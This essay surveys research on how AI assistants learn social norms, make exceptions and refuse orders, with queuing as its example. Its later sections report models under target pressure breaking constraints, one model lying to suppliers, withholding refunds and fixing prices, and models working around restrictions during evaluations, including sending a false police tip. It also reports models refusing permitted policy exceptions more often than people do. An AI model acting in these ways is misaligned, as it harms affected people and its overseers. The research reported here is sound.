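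NormGym includes a similar test with a more encouraging result. Li and colleagues took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded every time and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as leaving by the same door or pausing after each move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight. It did worse on the other two, each of which forbade using a certain door. For one of them, it inferred rules about queuing and right of way from the pauses.

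Several differences between the studies probably explain the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol is much stronger than the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model that played the newcomer in the debates, and than the models inside the modules. The test also used only norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had already mastered. A red cross in NormGym follows a single move, so the agent can see what caused it, whereas a refusal in the debates applies to a whole message with many features. NormGym's newcomer also often skips the irrelevant habit by chance and gets no penalty. The debating newcomer would need the same kind of evidence to tell that a habit is irrelevant.

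The two studies also measure different things. A NormGym agent that copied the pauses but kept the real norm would still get a full score, while Wynn and colleagues counted every copied habit. Leading models could therefore do well in NormGym and still pick up false rules. When Li and colleagues split the agents' final guesses into separate rules, 43 per cent of Claude Opus 5's rules were neither part of the norm nor implied by it. In one case, it correctly described a bent queue but added an exit route and several areas to keep out of. These extra rules may do little harm in a short errand, but an assistant that collected them for months could end up doing tasks in very roundabout ways.

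### Penalties outside the laboratory

Penalties in NormGym are public, immediate and unmistakable, whereas real sanctions often have none of these qualities. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that drivers honk to warn one another as well as to complain, and that a dissatisfied customer may leave a one-star review days after visiting a restaurant. An assistant that receives such a review has to work out which of its many actions on the day of the visit prompted it.

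Many sanctions never reach the offender. In *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020) collected reports of 1,507 norm violations from 257 people. People were more likely to confront offenders when they were the victims, had more power or valued the offender more. They were more likely to gossip when they had less power or when the violation was severe. According to *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, people in countries with higher median incomes tend to consider gossip more appropriate.

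This is a problem for an assistant that learns mainly from its own penalties. It might learn of small mistakes from people who felt able to complain, but never of a serious one that people discussed only after it had left. Complaints about a robot may also go to its owner or to the café's manager, and unless somebody passes them on, the robot will interpret silence as approval.

People partly overcome this by learning from what happens to others. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) emphasises that sanctions show bystanders what counts as acceptable. In two experiments for *The source of punishment matters* (Chen, Zeng and Ma, 2020), participants who saw somebody punished for sharing money unfairly were more inclined to regard unfair sharing as unusual and unacceptable if the punishment came from an uninvolved third party than if it came from the victim.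 An assistant could therefore learn more from a glare in a queue if it also noted whether the person glaring was the one wronged or a bystander.

Developers could also let assistants pool their experience. Vinitsky and colleagues imagine a shared database of sanctions that would help self-driving cars adapt to a city's driving customs. With such a record, a delivery robot could read about the bakery's queue before its first visit, so only one robot would have to learn by standing in the wrong place. The record would go out of date when the customs changed, and it would include any mistakes earlier robots made about why people were annoyed.

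None of the newcomers in NormGym could ask the other agents about the norm, whereas many people in an unfamiliar bakery would ask the last person in line whether this was the queue.

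## What to do when a norm stands in the way of the request

Even a robot that knows how the local queue works may be unable to both follow the norms and finish its errand. Suppose the café has sold out of coffee and the last cup belongs to another customer. The robot could bring back coffee only by stealing it, so it should return without any. Or suppose a colleague upstairs is about to faint and needs a sugary drink, but the queue will take sixteen minutes. Nearly everyone would want the robot to go straight to the front. In other cases nothing is urgent, and the requester orders the robot to push in.

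An assistant can keep the norm and still bring the requester something useful. Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When to Make Exceptions*, read the coffee request as covering a reasonable substitute, at a reasonable price and within a reasonable time, provided that fetching it doesn't endanger others or interfere with more important goals. On that reading, the robot could bring tea, try the next café, or offer to buy the cup from its owner. They also think the robot should give the requester's goals somewhat more weight than other people's. That is natural for an assistant but risky in a queue. In the earlier calculation, the robot pushed in when the requester's minutes counted 1.5 times as much as other people's.

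### Reasons for going to the front

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, asked people about 25 reasons for skipping a line: 12 at a deli, seven outside a bathroom and six at airport security. They recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read about one of the three places and said whether each reason made it acceptable to skip the line there.

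People's approval of cutting in line varied by degrees, whereas a flat rule against it would have led them to say no every time. At the deli, approval was highest for a diabetic who urgently needed sugar and lowest for a customer who just wanted a sandwich. In the version of the data that Jin and colleagues used, 88 per cent of 86 people would let the diabetic order first, while 5 per cent would let through an air passenger whose flight left in three hours.

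A slightly subtler rule would let people skip the line if they don't want what the others are queuing for. This explains why a customer who has dropped a spoon can ask for a new one. But the rule would make the diabetic wait, because the diabetic wants to buy food like everyone else. It would also let a customer skip the line to ask a string of questions about next week's catering order, which few participants thought was acceptable.

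Participants also rated the consequences in each scenario for the first, middle and last person in line, for everyone in line together, and for the person cutting in, from −50 ("a lot worse off") to +50 ("a lot better off"). They were asked, too, how things would go if everyone in that situation cut in, and their answers to this question tracked approval most closely. How much the person cutting in gained made no measurable difference, so Awad and colleagues infer that participants thought mainly about how much worse off others would be.

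That seems to conflict with the diabetic's case. However, the researchers compared people who had judged the same scenario, so the result shows only that participants who saw a bigger benefit were no more willing to approve than those who saw a smaller one. The differences between scenarios suggest that need does matter. Another deli customer was extremely hungry after a 24-hour fast for a colonoscopy. Approval was far lower for this customer than for the diabetic, although serving either would presumably take about as long. The obvious difference is that the diabetic is in danger.

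Awad and colleagues turned these findings into a model with three layers. The first holds the facts, such as the place and the reason for cutting in, the second holds a person's estimates of the consequences, and the third holds the verdict. Some facts affect the verdict directly, which represents quick judgment by rule, and others affect it only through the estimates, which represents slower thinking. In a later summary with the same title, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) report that the best version predicted 79 per cent of individual answers correctly. XGBoost, a widely used machine-learning method, did equally well, and a simpler method predicted 71 per cent. All these models used each person's own ratings of the consequences. A robot in a café would have to guess those ratings, so it would probably do worse.

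### What if everyone did that?

Philosophers use the term universalisation for the test of imagining that everyone felt free to act in the same way. In *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) measured how much this test contributes to people's judgments. They made 39 short scenes from a video game in which eight characters line up to fetch water. In each scene, one character leaves the line and heads straight for the water. One group of 49 people rated how acceptable this was, and another 50 rated how things would go if everyone felt free to do it.

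The researchers calculated what the departure did to everyone's total time:

ΔW = (total time if all stay in line − total time when one leaves) / time the last character needs if all stay in line

A positive ΔW means that the group as a whole got its water sooner. To measure universalisation, the researchers simulated all eight characters taking the shortest path to the water and compared their total time with the total when all stayed in line. They also measured inequality and how much time and how many places others lost.

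In one scene, characters are using a narrow path to a well two at a time when a third cuts the line. The group saves time overall and nobody loses much, but people still judged the act wrong. If everyone rushed for the path, they would block one another.

With all five measures, the model's predictions correlated at 0.89 with the average ratings of the 39 scenes. Without universalisation, the correlation fell to 0.84. The actual consequences explain most of the pattern, and universalisation adds a modest amount. The individual measures are harder to interpret, because they overlap and there were only 39 averages to fit. In the full model, for example, more inequality went with more approval, though hardly anyone would give that as a reason for cutting in. No participant condemned every departure from the line, a result that doesn't depend on the model.

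For a robot, asking "what if everyone did that?" is close to predicting what will happen. If a delivery robot's software sends it to the front of the line whenever the requester is busy, every robot with the same software will go there too.

A related test is whether the person a rule protects would agree to the exception. Awad and colleagues give the example of taking coffee grounds from a co-worker's desk, which may be fine if the co-worker would consent, knowing that they might run out one day and want some of yours. Imagined agreement can also justify more unusual acts. In one set of stories, a stranger offers a man named Hank money to damage his neighbour's property. Only 3 per cent of 60 people thought Hank could break all the neighbour's windows for $100, but many accept that he could paint the neighbour's mailbox blue for a million dollars, especially if he shared the money.

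Imagined agreement is easy to abuse because the person imagining it usually wants the answer to be yes. A robot under pressure to finish its errand could likewise wrongly assume that a cup's owner would let it use the cup.

### Exceptions and language models

Jin and colleagues used these experiments to test language models. Their 148 cases covered cutting in line, damaging a neighbour's property, and an invented summer-camp rule against cannonballing into the pool. The models had to predict whether most people would allow the exception. InstructGPT, one of the best models available in 2022, scored 54 out of 100, while random guessing scored 49. In nearly 99 per cent of its errors, it applied a rule that people would have relaxed. Its explanations usually quoted the rule and didn't mention what was unusual about the case.

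Before asking for a verdict, the researchers then had the model answer a series of questions, including what the rule was for and who would gain or lose from the exception. Its score rose to 64 overall and 62 on the cases about lines. The model did hardly better than guessing on questions about a rule's purpose, which may explain why its score rose so little.

Later models understand the purposes of rules much better. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that models' judgments about whether someone had violated a rule depended on both the rule's text and its purpose, and reliably tracked people's judgments. This held for smaller, cheaper models and when the researchers reworded the instructions.

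But a model that understands a rule's purpose may still refuse to make an exception. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) tested models and 303 people on the same policies, asking whether to allow a breach, such as a purchase $10 or $15 over a price limit. Off-the-shelf models refused significantly more often than people did. Google's Gemini models were the most flexible, and all the models made exceptions more readily in cases about traffic violations and customer service.

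This is nearly the opposite of the result in NormAct, where agents rarely followed the unstated norm about queuing. The tests used different models and tasks, but together they suggest that a model can be too strict about limits in its instructions and too lax about unstated ones. Being too strict about a price limit does little harm, because the requester can raise the limit, but a robot that refused to go to the front of a queue for a colleague about to faint would make a much worse mistake.

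### The fainting colleague in numbers

A designer could handle the conflict with a hard constraint, a penalty for each violation, or a strict ranking of norms. The made-up scoring scheme from the start shows how these approaches differ. A coffee earns 20 points, each minute subtracts 1, and paying subtracts 3. The queue takes sixteen minutes and either short cut takes one. For the fainting colleague, a drink is worth 100 points if it arrives within two minutes and 20 after that. For comparison, a healthy executive insists that a coffee within two minutes is also worth 100.

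Queuing scores 1 in every case. Pushing in scores 16 for an ordinary coffee and 96 for the executive or the colleague. Taking another customer's drink scores 3 points more than pushing in, because the robot doesn't pay.

The hard constraint forbids both shortcuts. The weighted version subtracts 30 for pushing in and 35 for taking a drink. The ranking puts helping someone in danger first, leaving other people's property alone second, and waiting one's turn third. The robot compares its options on the first norm, moves to the next only if they tie, and considers the errand's score last.

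| Treatment | Ordinary coffee | Impatient executive | Fainting colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | Queues | Queues | Queues, and arrives too late |
| Weighted cost | Queues | Pushes in | Pushes in |
| Strict ranking | Queues | Queues | Pushes in |

The hard constraint gives the wrong result in the colleague's case. Its designer could add an exception for medical emergencies, but Awad and colleagues' scenarios also include dropped spoons, broken ovens and missing toilet paper, and each exception would need its own definitions. Lieber's housekeeper had the same problem specifying an order for soupmeat.

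With the weighted cost, the robot correctly pushes in for the colleague, but it also pushes in for the executive, because pushing in earns 96 points for both. A cost above 95 would stop it from pushing in for either of them. The designer could fix this by capping the value that a requester may put on a coffee, but that would work only because the designer had already decided that a medical need matters more than impatience.

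The ranking leads to the right choice in all three cases here, but it works badly when small amounts are at stake. Suppose a healthy requester has a one-in-a-million chance of fainting before the coffee arrives, and a faster delivery would halve it. If the top norm covers any risk to anyone, the robot will cut in line every time, since no number of annoyed customers can outweigh a higher-ranked norm. A designer can set a threshold below which risks don't count, but then the robot's behavior depends heavily on where the threshold is. The same robot would also cut ahead of forty people to avoid taking one sugar lump from a stranger's saucer. Ranking the norm against cutting in line above the norm against stealing would be worse, because the robot would then steal someone's lunch to avoid stepping in front of one person.

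Penalties can reproduce a ranking if each is larger than everything below it combined. Suppose the errand's score can vary by at most 100 points and the robot can break each norm only once. A penalty of 101 for pushing in then outweighs any gain on the errand. The penalty for taking a drink must exceed 100 + 101, so 202 is enough, and the penalty for leaving someone in danger must exceed 100 + 101 + 202, so 404 is enough. As before, the designer has to know the largest possible gain, but now also how many times the robot could break each norm.

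### Programs that learn under norms

AIhub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) describes a way to calculate such penalties automatically, developed by Emery Neufeld, Agata Ciabattoni and Radu Florin Tulcan in work that won a distinguished paper award at the 2025 IJCAI conference. They use multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), in which a program learns by trial and error to pursue several goals at once, and treat each norm as a separate goal. Given a ranking of the norms, their method finds penalties large enough that an agent with the best possible policy breaks norms as little as it can and gives priority to those ranked highest.

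They tested it on an agent that collected resources on a grid. The agent had to reach a market by a deadline and stay out of dangerous areas, and the deadline took priority. It couldn't leave its starting area without crossing a dangerous one, so it crossed once. Later it could have crossed again to collect more resources, but it took the safe route. Similarly, a robot that has jumped the queue for a fainting colleague should go back to waiting its turn when it gets coffee for everyone else.

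An earlier technique rewarded agents for complying with norms, even when a norm did not apply. For example, a car logically satisfies the rule that it must stop if pedestrians are at a crossing whenever there are no pedestrians, so it can earn rewards on an empty road. It may then learn to dawdle and collect these rewards instead of finishing its journey. Penalising violations rather than rewarding compliance removes this incentive.

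Penalties can also handle duties that arise only after a breach. AIhub gives the example of a driver who must keep ten metres from the cars in front and behind. If the car behind comes too close, the driver should slow down and leave more room in front. On the coffee errand, a robot that has gone to the front of the queue should explain why and still pay. A hard constraint doesn't cover these duties, because it rules out pushing in altogether.

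In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little argue for stricter limits ("deontic" means concerned with obligation and permission). Their program observes shoppers who follow the norms in a simulated supermarket. If every shopper does the same thing in a given position, the program treats that action as obligatory. If shoppers do different things there, it permits all those actions and forbids everything else.

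For comparison, they trained an ordinary learner that gained 1,000 points for reaching the shopping baskets and lost 50 for each norm violation. It broke norms during training and sometimes afterwards, while the constrained program broke none. The constrained program also learned faster, because it had only one available action in 278 of the 349 positions where it had to act.

Some of these obligations are just habits. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that everybody may walk down the same aisle because it is the shortest. A more serious problem arises when the program has no permitted action because no shopper has demonstrated the situation it is in. Their simulation avoids this because every action has a predictable result, but in a real café, the fainting colleague could easily be such a situation. Scheutz and Little suggest that the program could fall back on more general obligations it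 has learned, or consult a large AI model with background knowledge.

Scheutz had earlier worked on a weighted method, of the kind Malle and colleagues cite, that can briefly suspend a weaker norm to satisfy a stronger one. This method suits the fainting case better, but it was feasible only in small simulated worlds.

None of these calculations includes the simplest action, which is for the robot to tell the people in the queue that a colleague is about to faint and ask to go first. Asking takes a few seconds, and the customers are the ones entitled to give up their places. If they agree, the robot breaks no norm and doesn't have to guess whether they would agree. It does have to tell the truth, because customers who found out that robots invented emergencies would soon stop letting them through.

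### Declining an order

When a requester says "just take that one," the request is clear, so the robot has to refuse if it is to leave the cup alone.

In *Why robots need to be able to say ‘No’* (Robohub, 2016), Scheutz gives everyday examples of instructions a robot might have reason to refuse. A small child tells a daycare robot to throw a ball out of the window. A distracted owner tells a household robot to run the waste disposal with spoons still in it. A driver tells a car to back up when a dog is asleep behind it. His group's robot had a general rule that it may decline an instruction if carrying it out could cause harm. The rule is broad, since even carrying a hot coffee could cause harm, but it only permits the robot to refuse and never requires it to. Scheutz adds that robots should never do anything illegal, which would rule out stealing the cup but, in most places, not jumping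 the queue.

In 2015, Briggs and Scheutz described a robot that, before obeying, checks whether it knows how to do the task, is physically able to do it, and can do it now, whether the speaker has the standing to ask, and whether obeying would break a norm. In a demonstration, a small robot refused to walk off the edge of a table, then did so once a person promised to catch it. The promise removed the reason for refusing. A requester who says "the owner told me I could have that cup" may do the same, if the robot has grounds to believe it.

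An order can fail several of these tests. Suppose Alice asks a robot to bring her Bob's backpack so she can try to guess his laptop password, and the backpack is too heavy for the robot to lift. If the robot mentions only the weight, Alice may conclude that a stronger robot would have helped her. She may overestimate what the robot can lift if it says only that helping her would be wrong.

Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing Is Wrong… and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, tested which reasons people want to hear when a robot refuses an order. They showed 97 people videos of someone telling a small robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. The cup was empty or held water or hot coffee. Participants knew that pushing was somewhat difficult for the robot and throwing was nearly impossible. Each participant saw three of the nine orders, with four refusals for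 each, and picked the refusal they preferred for each order.

| Reason in the preferred refusal | Choices out of 291 |
|---|---|
| It would be wrong | 132 |
| It would be wrong, and the robot would probably fail | 126 |
| The robot would probably fail | 13 |
| No reason | 20 |

The moral reason appeared in 89 per cent of the choices, and preferences hardly changed with what was in the cup or how hard the act was. One participant objected that a robot's ability to throw things shouldn't decide whether it throws liquid on unsuspecting people. Participants who wanted both reasons often said people should know what the robot can do, or that the practical reason would discourage people from asking again.

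The case for adding the practical reason may be stronger than these figures suggest. Hanson and colleagues had already told participants about the robot's limits, so they didn't need the robot to explain them. Participants also considered even the order with the empty cup fairly wrong, at 4.7 on a scale from 1 to 7. It is less clear what people would want to hear about a milder wrong, such as pushing into a queue. A robot could say that pushing in would be unfair to the people waiting, and that it will queue and be back in sixteen minutes. This would tell the requester how long the coffee will take, which is probably their real concern.

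### Pressure from the goal

Most assistants that break norms have not been ordered to. They do so because it is the easiest way to reach a target. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested 12 models on 40 simulated tasks with a performance target. Nine models violated constraints in 30 to 50 per cent of their runs, although the best model did so in only about 1 per cent. When asked separately to judge their actions, the models often recognised them as unethical.

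That last result suggests that the models had learned the relevant norms, though they may not have considered them when they acted. The gap between the best model and the rest is encouraging because it shows that an agent can pursue a target without routinely breaking rules.

Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, has a model run a simulated vending-machine business and scores it on the money it makes. In the version used in early 2026, Andon Labs instructed the model to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. Claude Opus 4.6 made more money than earlier models. It also promised a customer a refund and didn't pay it, lied to suppliers, and coordinated prices with competing machines.

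"Whatever it takes" asks for effort and ingenuity, and the usual limits still apply. A shop owner who said this to a new manager would be shocked to find that the manager had cheated customers, so the instruction is a weak defence of the model's behaviour. A better defence is that the customers weren't real, and a model that realised this may have treated the task as a game. In that case, the test is weaker evidence of how the model would run an actual shop.

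In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described incidents in which its Claude models had taken unintended actions during tests and internal work. The incidents involved real people and live websites, including some that US government agencies run. In most cases, the model met a restriction and worked around it when it should have stopped. In one case, which Fortune also reported that month, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

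The list of incidents shows that the problem also occurs outside simulations. It can't be used to estimate how often models behave this way, because it leaves out the tasks in which they stopped as they should have. In the queue scenes in NormAct, an agent may not have noticed that anyone was waiting. That explanation is less likely for these incidents, because a model that works around a restriction has usually run into it first.

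Developers can make this behaviour more likely by how they score agents. If they reward only finished tasks, an agent that stops at a restriction and reports the problem scores no higher than one that does nothing. Joint success removes the reward for breaking a norm, but an agent still scores zero if it returns without coffee because the only cup belonged to someone else. The score suits NormAct, where every errand can be completed without breaking a norm. For errands that can't, a test should give full marks to an agent that respects the norm and tells the requester why it stopped.

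## Whose norms an assistant should follow

A robot sent to buy coffee could follow the customs of the person who sent it, those of the town where it buys the coffee, or those of the people its errand affects. Suppose the requester grew up in a city where people get served by pressing towards the counter, but everyone in the town queues. By her customs, it would be feeble for the robot to wait eight minutes behind other customers, but by the town's customs it would be rude for it to press forward.

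*Waiting in Line Around the World*, an article from the University of Virginia's Darden business school, describes how much queuing customs differ. Britain put queuing rules into its citizenship test. In Japan, a ski-lift seat may go up empty because the staff won't assume that strangers are willing to share. Israelis have a saying that "the shy always lose". The article draws on years of travel and research by Elliott Weiss and his co-authors, so it is better evidence that customs differ than of how common each one is.

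Differences between countries in how people queue are easy to exaggerate. *Civility as Politeness During COVID-19* argues that an Italian would know how to stand in line in the United States, and an American in Italy. Exceptions to the usual rules may be harder for a visitor to learn. Mexicans, for example, say that "he who went to La Villa lost his chair", which *Development and Psychometric Assessment of the Consumer Socio-Cultural Premises Scale in Mexico* explains as a warning that careless people lose their place. Customs also differ within a country. *Cutting in Line* describes banks where customers try to get ahead by giving an excuse, and other queues where people aggressively prevent anyone from cutting in.

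It is sensible to follow the requester's own customs when a choice affects only her. In a queue, other people bear the delay, which is a reason to follow their customs instead. These are usually also the customs of the place, but they can differ, as when a tour group fills the café and crowds the counter. If a few locals are still waiting in line, the robot can join them. The requester then waits a few minutes longer, but nobody has grounds for complaint.

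The opposite case is easier. Suppose a requester from a country with strict queues sends the robot to a bar where everybody calls out orders. Local custom allows the robot to call out too, but she may find this embarrassing and tell it to hang back. A requester can add to the limits that local people demand, though she can't remove the ones that protect them. She can't always add courtesies, however. If the robot follows her custom of letting elderly people go first, it also delays everyone behind it.

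### What models know about other places

An assistant can follow local customs only if it knows them. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025), 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 15 behaviours in ten situations, such as singing on a bus or arguing in a library. Societies that put care and liberty ahead of loyalty, authority and purity were more permissive overall, especially about behaviour that people consider vulgar, but less permissive about behaviour that bothers others in a particular situation. In 26 societies with data from twenty years earlier, norms had become more permissive on the whole but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate acts. An assistant that learned norms from old writing may therefore be out of date, even if the writing came from the user's country.

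Some of this variation is predictable. In *Same flavours, different taste buds*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2026) present a model that explains 88 per cent of the variance in these ratings from how much concern a behaviour raises, what kind of concern it is, and how sensitive each society is to that kind. Much of that variance presumably comes from differences between behaviours that every society recognises, since people nearly everywhere object more to shouting than to talking. The figure therefore doesn't measure how well the model predicts what is peculiar to one society.

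Language models are poor at predicting how norms differ between societies. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict the average rating in each of the 90 societies. The models predicted differences between societies that were less than half as large as the real ones. They were also weak at predicting which societies would be stricter. For a typical scenario, their estimates correlated with the survey at only 0.23 to 0.33. They did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more about how cultures differ on the first two.

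Asking in the local language helped only a little. Participants in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model reproduced the difference between the two countries in either English or Arabic. The survey's participants were mostly young and many were students, but GPT-5 did barely better when the researchers asked it about students specifically. Queuing was not among the 15 behaviours, so a model might know more about queues than these results suggest.

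When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. NormBank and *Moral Stories* also favor American norms because of who wrote them, so an assistant that treats those collections as general knowledge will apply American expectations to other societies. The collections can't be the whole cause of the models' default, because models learn from far more text. The default ratings also matched the models' estimates for the United States better than they matched Americans' actual ratings, which ranked between 4th and 24th closest of the 90 societies.

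A model can infer where a user comes from and still not use that fact. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, gave models conversations with clues to a user's country, such as the name of a French shop, and then asked for a temperature, distance or price. After two clues, the models identified the country almost perfectly but still often answered in the wrong units. Telling the strongest models to work out the user's background before answering largely fixed this. As in NormAct, the models had knowledge that they didn't apply until prompted to.

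An assistant should use the units of the user's own country, because only the user reads the answer. But training an assistant to adapt to its user in everything would make the queue problem worse, because a robot that correctly inferred that its requester comes from a city without queues would push in.

### Rules with no apparent point

Some local customs don't seem to protect anyone. Suppose the regulars at a bakery tap the counter twice before they order. A robot that has to order quickly might skip the tap because it doesn't affect the bread or the other customers.

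Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2019), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule silly if obeying it gives nobody else a direct material benefit, and important if it does. Their main example comes from studies of the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows, use only dark feathers, and keep the arrows warm in smoke. In one season they carried 402 arrows on nine trips and used nine of the arrows, since they shot most of their game with a shotgun. One man makes his arrows differently, very long and with bright feathers, and the others mock him. An AI system that watched them to learn arrow-making might still leave out everything that doesn't help an arrow fly.

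The paper offers an explanation of why groups have such rules. In its model, members of a group repeatedly meet in pairs, one as the potential victim and the other as a bystander, along with an outsider who may break a rule. Some members, called punishers, always react when a rule is broken, and the rest never do. Punishers give up a little of their score at every meeting to show that they are punishers, and the outsider obeys only if the bystander is one. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 point when the outsider obeys and loses 1 point otherwise. If the rule is silly, the victim's score stays the same either way.

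Leaving aside the cost of signalling, membership is worth having if more than half the members are punishers. Nobody knows the true share, so each member estimates it as

α / (α + β)

where α is the number of punishers the member has met and β the number of non-punishers, each added to a starting value that stands for earlier experience. A member who no longer expects to gain can leave for a payoff of 0.

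A member can learn whether a bystander is a punisher as well from a meeting over a silly rule as from one over an important rule, and without the risk. Suppose she starts with α = 1.2 and β = 0.8, which gives an estimated 60 per cent chance that a bystander is a punisher. Meeting one non-punisher lowers the estimate to 1.2/3, or 40 per cent, and leaving the group begins to look sensible. If all the group's rules are important, she can find out whether that bystander was unusual only by risking more losses. If nine meetings in ten concern silly rules, she can observe several more bystanders while risking almost nothing.

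Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members for each setting. They varied the proportion of silly rules, the cost of signalling, the true share of punishers and how firmly members held their initial beliefs.

| Situation | True share of punishers | Members' initial estimate | Effect of many silly rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled group | 60% | 60%, held firmly | More groups shrink and collapse as signalling gets dearer |
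| False alarm | 60% | 60%, held loosely | More groups survive, if signalling is cheap |
| Real decline | 40% | 60%, held loosely | Groups break up sooner, if signalling is cheap |

In the false alarm, about 75 per cent of the groups where nine in ten meetings were silly survived 250 important meetings per member, with an average of 50 members left. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before they settled down. Breaking up sooner in a real decline also benefits members, because they lose by staying in a group where most bystanders do nothing.

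The rules have to take little from the group's members. When 60 per cent of members are punishers, an important meeting is worth 0.2 points to the victim, and so 0.1 on average to a member who is the victim half the time. A punisher who signals ten times for each important meeting therefore breaks even if each signal takes away 0.01 points. In the settled groups, when each signal took away 0.02 points, those with the most silly rules collapsed rapidly, while those with the fewest kept their size.

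The explanation also assumes that people who object to a skipped tap would object to theft. If the bakery's customers enforced the tap but ignored stolen bread, newcomers would learn nothing useful from the tap. The simulations don't test whether real people are consistent in this way.

If they are, a robot that skips the tap may do some harm even though the tap is pointless. When customers scold the robot as they would a person, everyone present learns that people still enforce the bakery's rules. Nobody learns this if the customers ignore the lapse because it is only a robot, and in a bakery full of robots people would have few chances to find out what their neighbours will enforce. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise this possibility for self-driving cars among human drivers but do not settle it. The robot may also be wrong about which rules are pointless. For example, queuing along the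 bakery wall looks arbitrary, but it leaves room for the door to open.

An assistant still need not treat all enforced rules alike. If it can't obey every rule, it should give up the silly ones first, so a robot fetching a drink for a fainting colleague can skip the tap. The model also doesn't show that pointless rules are good in general, since expensive ones destroyed groups. Its definition of silliness covers only effects on other people. One of the paper's examples is a dress code requiring a head covering in public. Nobody else suffers materially if someone goes without, but the rule may weigh heavily on the person who has to obey it, and the simulations leave out that burden.

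### Norms that people enforce and shouldn't

A whole community can enforce a norm that is wrong. Leibo and colleagues, who think a shared sense of what is appropriate helps people live together, acknowledge that people once considered slavery appropriate. They also cite research finding that women volunteer for necessary but unrewarding work more often than men, are asked to do it more often, and agree more often when asked. An assistant told to find someone to take minutes could learn this pattern from a few years of office email and ask a woman, which would complete the task quickly and quite possibly draw no complaints.

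An assistant can know about such a pattern without approving of it. It needs the knowledge to avoid repeating the pattern, and to warn a requester that her uncle will object to what she plans to wear, which is useful to her whether or not she wants to please him. The formula that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggested allows for this distinction, because a program can accurately estimate how likely people are to judge an act wrongful even if its designer sets the loss for that judgment to zero. The designer still has to decide which norms to treat this way.

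Developers of cultural datasets and models recommend something similar. *CRISP* (2026) describes its norms as references for a context and warns against predicting individuals' behavior from their cultural identity. *NORMCRAFT* (2026) says users should be able to contest a norm the system generates and decline advice based on it. This protects the user but not the woman asked to take the minutes, because she never sees the advice.

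The strongest objection to treating norms as mere facts is that an assistant helps sustain the norms it follows. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulations, norms survived because newcomers copied what they saw. Each time an assistant asks a woman to take the minutes, it gives people and other assistants another example to learn from, however it represents the norm's fairness internally. One model may also make the same choice in thousands of offices, far more than one prejudiced manager could reach.

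Refusing to follow a norm can also harm people, since neighbours may punish a requester whose assistant defies a custom without being asked to. It therefore matters who bears the burden of the norm. Darden reports that in the United Arab Emirates, Emiratis often walk to the front of a line, and that people widely accept this. If a robot lets an Emirati customer pass, its requester waits a minute longer, but if it claims the privilege for an Emirati requester, everybody it overtakes has to wait, and their silence is weak evidence that they consider this fair. There is a good case for yielding to a doubtful norm while declining to use it against others, though even yielding adds a little to its support.

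Somebody must also judge which norms are doubtful, and a developer in California may mistake an unfamiliar norm for an unjust one. In *Societal and technological progress* (2025), Leibo and colleagues argue against a single standard for every community, because a model designed to satisfy everyone may satisfy no one. They propose that communities shape the norms of the AI systems they use, within broader limits that society sets. This is reasonable for a comedy forum but helps less with an unjust norm, because the people the norm harms may have little say in their own community, and people disagree about what the broader limits should be.

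### One assistant in fifty queues

*Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) separates norms between people from norms that people expect an AI system to follow when it deals with them. It classes restaurant manners as norms between people for now, since AI systems don't dine out, but adds that the boundary may move. It also notes that people may expect more deference from a machine than from another person. Queuing norms, for example, developed among people, who get tired of standing and can be in only one place at a time. If customers expect more deference from a robot, they might want it to let them go first even when it arrived before them.

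Software can join the same online queue many times. Suppose 200 people want 100 tickets, each person may buy one, and the site puts all the places in its queue in random order. Everyone has a 50 per cent chance. If one person's assistant takes 50 places, that person is almost certain to get a ticket, and everybody else's chance falls to 49.7 per cent. That loss is too small for anyone to notice, but together the others lose exactly what the requester gains. If all 200 people use such assistants, each person's chance returns to 50 per cent, and the site has 10,000 places to manage. The norm of one place each still makes sense if it applies to requesters and not to programs.

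Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that people entitled to use an online service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent, because the agent only exercises a right its user already has. A site may have reason to stop a subscriber from lending her account to a friend, because the friend might otherwise have paid, but a program would not have bought a subscription. The paper compares choosing an agent to choosing a browser.

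In return, agents should identify themselves and the people who authorised them. If a person could have visited a site anonymously, the agent would only need to show that somebody had authorised it. Sites should disclose which agents they block and why, and restrict them only to prevent concrete harms, using the least restrictive means that work. The paper accepts server costs, fraud, safety and other people's privacy as grounds for restriction, and in exceptional cases the wish to keep a space for humans. It argues against restricting agents to protect a site from competition, and questions doing so to protect advertising revenue, since the law already lets people block advertisements.

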